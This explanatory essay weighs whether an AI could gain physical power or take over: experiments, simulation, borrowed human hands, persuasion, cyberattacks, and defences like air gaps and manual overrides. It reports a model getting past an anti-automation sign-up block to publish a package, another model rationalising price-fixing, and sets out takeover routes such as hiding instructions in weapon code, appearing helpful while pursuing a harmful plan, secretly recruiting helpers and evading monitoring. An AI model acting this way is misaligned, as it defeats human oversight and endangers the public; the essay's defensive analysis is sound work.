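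In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, although legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The improvement still suggests that AI systems can acquire the skill of dealing with real customers.

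The simulations have become harder too. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year, and a competitive version in which several AI systems each run a vending machine. Judging such systems by money alone can reward harmful conduct. Anthropic reports that in one business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. Outside a simulation, price-fixing makes real customers pay more.

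### Which skills carry over

Searching the web, keeping accounts and writing emails work the same way in a simulated shop as in a real one. A supplier's answers are harder to simulate. An AI model can write a realistic reply from a wholesaler, but it doesn't have limited stock or more valuable customers to supply first. A simulated supplier may therefore accept terms that a real one would refuse.

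Physical delivery is the part of the simulation that carries over least to the office. The simulated machine can be filled by sending a message to another program, but in the office a person has to carry the goods, and may be late or put them in the wrong place. An AI system can sometimes cause physical effects through software alone, for instance by gaining access to a computer that controls machinery, but it can't restock a fridge that way.

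Even an attack carried out entirely through software can stall for lack of means and access. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its exercise. It reached the internet at action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69, but did not publish the package until about action 1,395. It spent much of the time in between trying to get an account with the software library, which had protection against automated sign-ups. The model had no phone number and no money to buy one, but it eventually registered without either. The library removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside computers had already installed it.

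## Could a sufficiently capable planner do without real-world trial and error?

A sufficiently capable planner probably couldn't do entirely without real-world trial and error, though it might need far fewer experiments than people do. Claude Mythos 5 could take over a thousand actions trying to register with a software library because it lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. When a plan depends on a new drug, machine or weapon, each failure uses up time and materials, and it may alert the people the plan would harm. A planner that could work out the results in advance would avoid those failures, so its victims might get no warning.

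### Why sceptics think experiments are unavoidable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a plan in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI far more capable than people. The AI works out how to build machines atom by atom, secretly makes vast numbers of tiny robots, and uses them to attack everyone at once. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that a chess program can look many moves ahead because it knows the rules exactly, while inventors have to find out how their materials behave. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. Lee expects atomic-scale machines to take years of similar work, with expensive equipment and many human helpers, who would want to know what they were building.

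In a follow-up for Understanding AI, *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee argues that even a good simulator wouldn't remove the need for this work, because building an accurate one also takes a lot of real-world data. Lee calls gathering data "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". In the braking example, someone had to measure the wet road's grip, because no amount of simulated driving on a dry road could reveal that it was half that of the dry road.

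*Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues from the history of technology that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage in the physical world without human help. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky ("EY"), a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. He had suggested that an AI could order custom proteins by email and persuade someone to mix them into a microscopic factory. According to the post, inventions without much earlier work to build on have taken decades. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and the first mass-produced one took another 23. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but by then engineers had been building aircraft for forty years.

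That number is weak. The submarine, one of the post's examples, took 63 years to get from a working prototype to sinking a warship, but a reader pointed out that there was little pressure to develop it for much of that time. Other inventions had to wait for better materials. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a more careful method, which is to choose one technology, state exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and estimate how long it would need.

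The post's vaccine example is more informative. Mass production of an mRNA vaccine came 36 years after researchers first synthesised one. Yet in 2020 Moderna made its first batch against COVID-19 only 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The technology was the same, but by 2020 people already knew most of what they needed. So how long an AI would take depends heavily on how much of the necessary knowledge already exists.

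In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin thinks that "mastery of the physical world must flow through interaction with the physical world", because papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an invention to work the first time. Constantin used to think that AI systems were not on course to match human intelligence and now expects them to do so sooner or later, but still holds this view about the physical world. Constantin is willing to bet that no drug will enter human trials without earlier tests on cells or molecules in a laboratory.

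Constantin will probably win that bet, but the result would be weak evidence about what AI can do. Such tests are cheap compared with a human trial, so even a company that fully trusted its AI would run them. Constantin had also expected nobody to invest serious money in AI-trained industrial robots, because simulated training worked poorly and real training was expensive. Investors then put $675 million into one robot company alone, which suggests that the need for real-world data can make a technology expensive without stopping its development.

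The newest sceptical argument concerns data that do not exist. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that for most jobs the written record contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. Training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until someone offers it to them, so an AI that learned more efficiently from its data would still not find them. This argument is harder to answer than the one from history because it doesn't depend on how slowly people have worked.

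### How better reasoning could replace experiments

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, another LessWrong post, argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how an environment works. Someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre square is a good opening move without playing a hundred random games. In the notation used earlier, a planner that knows T(s′ | s, a), the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the reward R(s, a) can in principle calculate a good policy, and would learn nothing new about the world from further practice.

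In the comments on the post, critics replied that people need experience to find out how the environment works. The post's author answered that there are other ways to find out than building something and watching it fail. Engineers could learn enough from small experiments, including some that involve no rockets, to build a rocket that works the first time, the author argued, but they build prototypes because that usually costs less.

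One critic gave the example of a pinball machine. Tiny bumps in the table and wear on the bumpers change where the ball goes, so no intelligence could play an unfamiliar table expertly after seeing only a photograph. But a sufficiently capable one could avoid thousands of practice games by rolling the ball across the table from several directions, filming it, and calculating the rest. In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment, too, a few measurements provided most of the information needed.

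Both sides of that exchange agreed that measurement can replace much of the practice. They disagreed about whether people have already made the measurements a planner would need for something like atomic-scale machinery. The post's author pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its training data had been available to everyone, but human researchers had not managed to extract the answer from it. However, that data consisted of about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over several decades. AlphaFold is good evidence that a better reasoner can get more out of old experiments, but no such records exist for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

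Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that experiments would limit an AI's speed. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

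They then list ways to shorten the slow part. A planner could re-examine old data, replace one slow test with many quick ones, or combine several tests and do more analysis to separate the results. It could also choose a design that works whichever of its guesses is right, like the car that always starts to brake at 30 metres. Bostrom told Lee much the same in an interview, saying that a smarter designer would pick a structure that tolerates uncertainty, like Lego bricks that click into place without careful measurement.

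Yudkowsky and Soares give Einstein's general theory of relativity as an example of learning from old data. They say that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory before astronomers confirmed one of its new predictions during an eclipse in 1919, because it had already explained a known oddity in the orbit of Mercury. The same oddity also shows how old data can mislead. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed it to an undiscovered planet close to the Sun. His guess was reasonable, since he had correctly predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but astronomers had to look for the new planet to find out that it didn't exist.

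The experiments an AI still needed might not look suspicious. *Contra EY* itself describes a scenario in which an AI spends decades running experiments that people believe will improve their lives. One reader thought the need for secrecy could greatly slow an AI's research, while human cooperation would let it work much faster than people do. An AI with a harmful plan would therefore have a good reason to seem helpful and do its research openly.

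Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers the argument about missing data. A neural network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. An AI working inside a data centre might therefore invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. Gathering the examples it needed from the real economy could then take only months. Reed doubts that anyone could recognise such an algorithm without a wide range of real tasks to test it on. Forethought replies that the AI would have some real tasks, including AI research.

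On this account, the AI still learns from the physical world, but much faster. The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether the remaining experiments would take months or decades, and whether people would recognise the purpose of those experiments.

### Two bombs, one predicted correctly

The atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, worked even though nobody had ever set off a bomb of its design. It fired one piece of uranium into another, so that together they could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, calls its success "a mathematical certainty" in the laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*.

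But the designers had done many experiments. Carr (2020) stresses in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that they rigorously tested every component. They could fire the gun without causing a nuclear explosion, and measure the behaviour of uranium in small amounts. They skipped only the full test, partly because enriched uranium was so scarce. They did not trust their calculations for a second, more complicated design, which squeezed plutonium from all sides, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert three weeks before Hiroshima. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the success of that test made them more confident that the simpler bomb would work too.

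The Castle Bravo test, by contrast, was more than twice as powerful as predicted. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

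Many books attribute the error to one overlooked reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly failed to realise that the heavier one, lithium-7, would also produce tritium, which releases a lot of energy when it fuses. This explanation is plausible, because a paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one route for this reaction at about a seventh of the modern value, and by July researchers at Los Alamos had raised their estimate more than sixfold.

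Bates and Chadwick (2024) call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They work at Los Alamos, where they and their colleagues recalculated the explosion with modern programs and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A separate calculation at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory gave a similar result. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations were wrong about something else, perhaps how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme heat and pressure, and they say the true cause may never be known.

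Their correction supports both sides of the dispute. An AI that had read everything written about Castle Bravo would have learned the wrong lesson, because the mistake appears in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular books. But calculation alone was enough to find the mistake, without another explosion, although the calculations could draw on seventy years of additional measurements, including data from many later tests.

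The Hiroshima bomb was more predictable because its designers could test the parts separately and under realistic conditions. In 1954 no laboratory could reproduce the conditions inside an exploding hydrogen bomb, so some of the numbers in the calculation were educated guesses. The Hiroshima prediction also didn't have to be as precise, because the scientists mainly needed to know that the bomb would explode. Castle Bravo was a success as a weapon too, but the error in its predicted size mattered most to people nearby, whose safety depended on how large the explosion would be.

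A planner that does not care about bystanders can therefore tolerate larger errors than an engineer who does. One of Lee's readers made the related point that destroying things is much easier than creating them. For example, disabling a car takes far less knowledge than making one drive itself.

### What a second attempt is worth

Both bombs were single devices. A plan to take control of a country would have many steps, and small risks add up. Suppose a plan has fifty steps, each of which works 98% of the time. If any failure ruins the plan, the chance that it succeeds is

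0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the planner can notice each failure and retry that step once. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which has a probability of 0.02² = 0.0004. The chance of success becomes

(1 − 0.0004)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98

These figures assume that a failure at one step does not change the odds at any other, and that a failed first attempt does not change the odds of the second. The assumption about retries is doubtful, since the mistaken belief that spoiled the first attempt may well spoil the second. But links between the steps can help the planner. If all fifty steps depended on one assumption with a 98% chance of being right, and nothing else could go wrong, the whole plan would succeed 98% of the time without retries.

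| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Fifty steps, no retries | 36% |
| Fifty steps, one retry each | 98% |
| Fifty steps, one retry each, but retries work only half the time | 61% |
| Fifty steps, one retry each, but people notice three in ten first failures and stop the plan | 73% |
| Ten steps, no retries | 82% |
| Fifty steps that each work 99.96% of the time, no retries | 98% |

A better planner can improve its odds, as the last two rows show, by finding a shorter plan or by making each step more reliable, choosing designs that work despite what it doesn't know. But matching the benefit of a single retry through reliability alone is hard, because the planner would have to cut failures from one in 50 to one in 2,500.

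Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes as an example of how people manage when they can't easily try again. Engineers spend years getting a probe right before launch, but they also make second attempts possible by equipping it with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth. If their first idea for an experiment turns out badly, they can try another without launching a new spacecraft.

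The fourth row applies to an AI that has to hide its plan. At 98% reliability, fifty steps produce one failure on average, and each failure gives people a chance to notice. The result in that row also depends on the AI recognising its own failures. If a robot reports a successful grasp while the cup is still on the shelf, it will not try again.

### A drug designed in eighteen months

Better reasoning greatly reduced the number of experiments needed to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, but did not eliminate them. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. It began work in 2019 and had picked its candidate by early 2021, after making and testing fewer than 80 molecules, whereas drug companies often make thousands.

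Trials in people began within about a year. In a mid-stage trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out slightly less. These results were promising, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients, too few to establish that the drug works.

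On September 9, 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The company says this is the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

The design therefore took about 18 months, and everything after it will have taken about nine years. As with the shopping trip, the slow part takes up nearly all of the time, so even an AI that designed the molecule instantly would have cut the total wait for patients by only about a seventh.

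Some of those nine years went on raising money, recruiting patients and satisfying regulators rather than waiting for lungs to change, and a richer or less patient organisation could have moved faster. An AI that did not care about patients could ignore the many rules that exist to protect them, if it found people willing to help. But it would still have to wait to find out whether its drug worked. Most drugs that reach human trials fail there, even though their makers had good reasons to expect success.

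### Why mathematics needs no laboratory

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AlphaProof learned by a method related to AlphaGo Zero's and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects any invalid step. AI has since proved major research results.

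Mathematicians use trial and error too. They test conjectures on examples and abandon most of the arguments they try. But for an AI these attempts are computations, so it can make them as quickly and safely as AlphaGo Zero played its games. Many attempts can also run at once. In four days, 10,000 AI agents working on a problem would together do more than a century of work. Insilico cannot shorten its trial this way. Ten times as many patients would give a more precise answer, but a change that takes a year to appear in a patient's lungs would still take a year.

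A proof about the equations of fluid flow, however, establishes only what is true of the equations. They treat water as continuous, but real water consists of molecules. Somebody has to measure the water to find out where it departs from the equations.

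## Can an AI gain physical power without a body of its own?

An AI without a body could probably cause great physical harm through people and machines that already exist. Taking lasting control of the world would be much harder, and an AI that killed everyone would soon struggle to keep its own computers running.

Even a planner that needed very few experiments would need someone to run them and to build what it designed. People disagree about how easily it could get that help and how much the help would let it do.

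### An inventor without a factory

In Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), Timothy B. Lee argues that the best protection against a hostile AI is to keep people in control of power plants, factories, weapons and robots, a view Lee calls physicalism. The opposing view, singularism, is that a superintelligent AI could take over no matter what people did, so safety depends entirely on giving it good goals.

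Lee's main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb. Szilard could not build one by himself. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the American government later spent billions of dollars and employed tens of thousands of people on the project. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them. That July, Szilard and dozens of other scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use them unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms, but it had no effect.

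An AI that invented a weapon might keep more control over it than Szilard had over the atomic bomb. The 1945 bombs contained no software, but many modern weapons do, and an AI that wrote a weapon's control program could hide an instruction in it. The weapon's owners would have to check the code well enough to find the instruction.

Lee also thinks an AI would struggle to keep such a large project secret. The Manhattan Project gives mixed evidence. Most of its workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb, so people can make parts of a weapon without understanding the whole. But the army guarded the sites and censored letters, and Soviet spies still got in.

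Lee argues more broadly that people became powerful by forming large societies in which they could specialise. A modern weapons expert who travelled back 100,000 years would probably starve or be killed by Neanderthals before making a gun. A gun needs steel, which needs mines and furnaces, and those need other tools. Computer chips need even more infrastructure. Companies such as TSMC and Intel spend billions of dollars on a single chip factory, and its machines come from other specialised factories.

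An AI that wiped out humanity would lose the workers who repair power lines, drive delivery trucks and replace failed servers. Lee wrote in 2023 that few if any robots were agile enough to do these jobs, and that robots also need people to repair them. Lee expected any AI takeover to take decades, which would leave plenty of time to change course. Robots have improved a good deal since then but still cannot do most of this work.

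### Can a smarter AI get around limits outside itself?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and argue that power is what matters. By this definition, a language model that learns to design better bridges has become more capable, but it gains power only if somebody builds the bridges or gives it the money and machinery to have them built.

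The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI. An AI that rewrote its own code might reason better, but it would still have no factory, permit or bank account.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that this definition obscures how an AI could be obviously more intelligent than people. It compares intelligence to size. Whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person depends on how you measure size, but a jumbo jet is obviously bigger than both. The group also expects a superintelligent AI to help its developer overcome outside limits, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

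Carrying out a plan takes skill, resources, access and sometimes other people's tolerance. An AI may be able to improve its skill by itself, but people control most of the rest. Some skills, however, would help it get the rest. An AI that is better at persuasion can raise more money, and one that is better at breaking into computers can give itself access. How much power an AI could gain depends largely on how effective those particular skills would be at getting it resources, access and tolerance.

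### How an AI could borrow hands

By Lee's count, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* spends less than three pages on how a takeover might work in practice. Besides the tiny self-copying machines, Bostrom mentions a virus that wipes out humanity. The AI would use what he calls a "social manipulation superpower" to get help. He warns readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligent AI would probably think of a better plan than any person could. That is reasonable, but any plan still needs somebody or something to carry it out, so people can study the available means without knowing the plan.

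Yudkowsky and Soares list more ordinary routes in "How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask them for help. It could take over robots by hacking them or deceiving their owners, or a company might willingly put it in charge of a fleet. It might not need robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

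AI systems have already unintentionally led people to act. Because of a language model, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, so many users protested that the company soon restored it for paying customers. But none of these people had to keep a secret, break a law or work for months.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. A gang is closer to what a hostile AI would need, since its members break laws and keep quiet. But a boss has usually built the gang before going to prison, and its members know the others can hurt them if they talk. An AI would start without either advantage.

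*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes a woman who lost €830,000 because she believed she was dating an actor. Human criminals ran the fraud, but they convinced her with AI-generated photos and news articles. The case shows that someone can obtain a large sum without meeting the victim, and an AI with that much money could hire people.

If the helpers know what they are doing, the plan's secrecy depends on how many there are and how long they work. Suppose each has a 1% chance each month of telling somebody who stops the plan. With n helpers working for m months, the chance that the secret holds is

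0.99ⁿᵐ

The figure is 89% for two helpers over six months and 0.8% for twenty helpers over two years. Yudkowsky and Soares have something like the small group in mind, while Lee is thinking of a project that takes many people months or years.

An AI could try to divide a plan into jobs that look harmless, because helpers who do not know the purpose of their work cannot reveal it. It would then have to check work it cannot see, done by people who do not know which mistakes matter.

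### Persuasion in fourteen minutes

Lee doubts that an AI could inspire much loyalty, because people trust old friends more than strangers and are easier to persuade in person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used almost 19,000 text conversations to test how well AI persuades strangers. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

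The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, they moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while the AI systems moved opinions by about 13.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not clearly help. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to speeds and lengths similar to the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters.

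In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. So an AI can get money from strangers through text alone, and that money can pay for means it lacks. But giving to a well-known charity is legal, respectable and takes only minutes. Long replies full of facts may change people's minds about a policy without making them willing to risk prison or lie to their families for a year.

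Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The canvasser result casts some doubt on this prediction but does not refute it, since few donors would say that giving to charity was against their interests.

None of these experiments measured whether people would keep cooperating with an AI in secret over a long period. In a more relevant experiment, an AI would hire strangers for harmless jobs over several months and ask them to keep the work secret, and researchers would count how many told someone.

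Average effects can also mislead, because an AI does not need to recruit the average person. If one person in a million would knowingly help with a dangerous plan, an AI that talked to 100 million people could find 100 helpers. But if it asked everyone directly and one in a thousand reported it, there would be 100,000 reports. To avoid this, it would have to identify likely helpers through ordinary conversations, which its developer might be monitoring.

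### Novices in a laboratory

A recruit also has to be able to do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best language models of the time, while the others had only the internet.

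Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without language models to 2.6 times that rate. The people with language models did tend to get further. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people with language models than without them completed the step.

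Language models helped novices much more when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that many of the novices' plans were bad, so poor manual skill doesn't fully explain their failures. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people had chosen the right materials and only 12 had then succeeded, a rate of 21%. But many of these 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those instead. Only 29 had used the right materials and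 method, so the success rate for the manual part could be as high as 41%.

The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial might therefore show a larger benefit. It might also show that manual skill is the main obstacle once the advice is right, since even the 29 people with a workable plan failed more often than they succeeded.

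The trial also provides little evidence about an AI that hires trained staff. They would make fewer mistakes than novices, but would also be more likely to recognise a dangerous experiment and refuse to do it.

Robots cannot yet replace these people. *LabVLA* (2026), a paper on training AI models to control laboratory robots, notes that AI can already design hypotheses and plan experiments, but a person still has to pick up the pipette. Its tests left out the contamination, varying chemicals and equipment drift found in real laboratories. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less with laboratory work.

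### How quickly the power came back

An AI could cause physical damage without helpers by taking control of equipment already connected to a computer. Lee asked a cybersecurity expert to name the most important attacks of this kind in the previous 15 years, and the expert chose three.

In 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the American or Israeli government, slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. In 2015 hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut power to about 200,000 people in Ukraine, but utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. In 2021 an attack on the billing system of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol from Texas to the south-eastern United States, shut the pipeline for a few days and caused brief fuel shortages.

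Lee is right that such attacks would not threaten humanity's existence even if AI made them 100 times as common and ten times as damaging, but "nuisance", Lee's word for them, is too mild. One pipeline shutdown in 15 years would become nearly seven a year. If each lasted 50 days instead of five, about one major pipeline would be out of service at any given time, which would do serious economic damage.

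The quick recovery in Ukraine also depended on having enough workers who could reach the equipment and run it by hand. Suppose a utility has ten crews and each takes four hours to restore a substation. They can restore ten substations in four hours, but 300 would take five days. Recovery takes much longer if the attack destroys machinery, because a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

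AI systems have become much better at breaking into computers since 2023, and in 2026 several broke into real companies' systems during tests. The number of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to the future. Past recovery times are a better guide, because recovery depends on workers, spare parts and manual controls, which change more slowly.

### Causing a catastrophe, seizing control and surviving alone

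Arguments about AI takeover often combine three outcomes that require very different physical means.

| Outcome | Physical means the AI needs | Does it still need people afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a catastrophe | One effective weapon or attack, with a few helpers or some hacked equipment | Only if it wants to keep running |
| Seizing control | Enough soldiers, police, weapons or robots to overcome resistance and keep people obedient | Yes, as workers |
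| Surviving without humans | Robots that can run and repair power stations, mines, chip factories and one another | No |

Lee's argument about data centres applies mainly to the last row. The need for maintainers might deter an AI that wanted to survive and understood that it depended on them. It would not deter an AI that did not care about surviving, an AI that wrongly believed its robots were ready, or a person who used an AI to kill others.

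An AI that seized control could keep its maintainers at work, as governments rule the workers they depend on. Getting people to obey in the first place is harder. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded a robot safety research organisation in September 2026, point out that a coup needs the support of individual soldiers. In a highly automated army, the support of a few commanders might be enough. An AI could then gain control through those commanders or through the software that runs the weapons.

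Surviving without people requires the most physical power, but perhaps less than Lee suggests. An AI might manage with one data centre that had its own solar panels and batteries, and would not have to keep the whole internet running. If 9% of the servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years.

During those years, its robots would have to learn to make replacements for everything that wears out. A thousand robots that doubled their number every year would become 128,000 after seven years, but only if they made every part themselves. If they couldn't make chips, their numbers would stop growing when the stock of chips ran out.

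### Keeping the means out of reach

Developers and regulators should test planning and acting separately, because one result can be a poor guide to the other. Someone who saw only the computer-based biology results would overestimate what novices could do with a model from 2025, but the laboratory trial alone might lead them to underestimate what novices could do with a better model. A developer could report how good a model's plans are, how well people and machines carry them out, and which equipment and accounts the model can use.

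Osogami proposes limiting how many actions AI agents may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, an agent could take T consecutive actions only after experience had shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Actions are easy to count, whereas nobody can observe everything an agent might affect. But the number of actions doesn't reflect what the agent is connected to. Ten commands to a chemical plant can do more harm than ten thousand moves in a game of Go, so an agent that controls machinery should have a much lower limit.

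Lee proposes that computers controlling critical equipment run on a separate network without an internet connection, and that workers on site control them. This separation, called an air gap, would block many remote attacks, but the 2010 worm probably crossed one on a USB drive that somebody carried into the Iranian plant. Operators would also have to check the separation regularly, because one wrong setting can undo it, as happened in Anthropic's security exercises.

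Manual controls let Ukraine's utility workers restore power. Lee suggests a similar override for driverless cars, so that a passenger could shut down the automated system and take the wheel. That would not help if a robotaxi is empty or its passenger cannot drive. Alt and colleagues warn that people lose the practical knowledge to run or even supervise a process after machines take it over. A utility that relies on manual controls therefore has to make its staff practise using them.

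If driverless cars cannot be made secure, Lee would consider limiting how many are on the road. The number that share the same software may matter more than the total. An attacker who took over a single fleet of 100,000 cars would control all of them, but only 10,000 if the cars were split into ten separate fleets and the attacker took over one. Limiting the number of driverless cars would lead to more deaths if they are safer than human drivers.

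In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan objects that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate power in companies and governments, which makes society less resilient. Limits on robots could have this effect. Suppose a government licensed only two manufacturers and kept a switch to turn off all their robots. Anyone who gained control of the switch could stop every hospital and warehouse that relied on those robots.

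Air gaps and manual controls carry less of this risk, because each utility can manage its own. Lee points out that they are also worth having even if no AI ever turns hostile, because terrorists and foreign governments attack the same equipment.

### Why robots are harder to recall than chatbots

A company can replace a faulty chatbot on its own servers within hours. But robots are in other people's warehouses, hospitals and homes, and Alt and colleagues note that someone may have to visit each one to shut it down or change it. If 100,000 household robots needed a visit and 500 technicians could each handle ten a day, the visits would take 20 days.

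A permanent network connection would let the manufacturer stop the robots remotely, but it would also give attackers a way to access them and raise privacy concerns in people's homes. Cutting the connection would not necessarily stop a robot, because some of its software has to run on board to react quickly enough. The manufacturer could make each robot stop unless it received new permission every hour. But then a network failure could stop a robot while it was lifting a patient, and a robot that could modify its own hardware might remove the device that enforced the rule.

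Finding dangerous behaviour before robots leave the factory is also difficult. Language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and Alt and colleagues expect advanced robots to do the same in simulators, where the world looks and feels artificial. Tests in real surroundings are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as checking whether a robot will hand a knife to a real toddler.

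Robots that read their surroundings also have weaknesses that a car's crash record would not reveal. In trials with real robots, researchers got around safety mechanisms using text on posters and bags, and the method worked in different lighting and from different angles. Driverless cars are only a limited guide to the safety of household robots, because a car's safety depends mostly on avoiding contact, while a household robot has to touch things all day.

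### Would competition hand over control anyway?

Limits on an AI's physical means work only if people keep them in place. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that companies might put AI systems in charge of robot fleets. They add that the longer AI takes to become dangerously capable, the more robots there will be for it to use. This weakens Lee's reassurance that a takeover would take decades, because companies might spend those decades building the robots that an AI would need.

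AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters, especially AI laboratories, governments and the military, will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without a formal decision by their hospitals. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

The figure for doctors is weak evidence about robots. A doctor can open a chatbot in seconds, but a hospital that wants robots has to buy them, make room for them and persuade patients and insurers to accept them. AI Futures Project itself expects more barriers in industry, though it thinks AI will help overcome them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite driverless cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand their tests.

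The military case is more worrying because an army may fear a rival more than an accident. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to give AI control of their weapons. If only one automates its army, it gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. Each country that automates also loses 4 points because it risks losing control.

| | Rival does not automate | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not automate | 0 | −10 |
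| Country automates | 6 | −4 |

The table shows the country's own score. The country scores higher if it automates, whether or not its rival does, and the same is true of the rival. Both therefore automate and score −4, although both would have scored 0 if neither had automated. With these numbers, warnings about the risk would not be enough to stop either country. Each would need confidence that the other was also holding back.

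Governments sometimes accept limits on military AI. In 2022 the United States publicly promised not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to keep than one about ordinary drones, because a country with reliable nuclear forces gains little by automating the decision to launch them.

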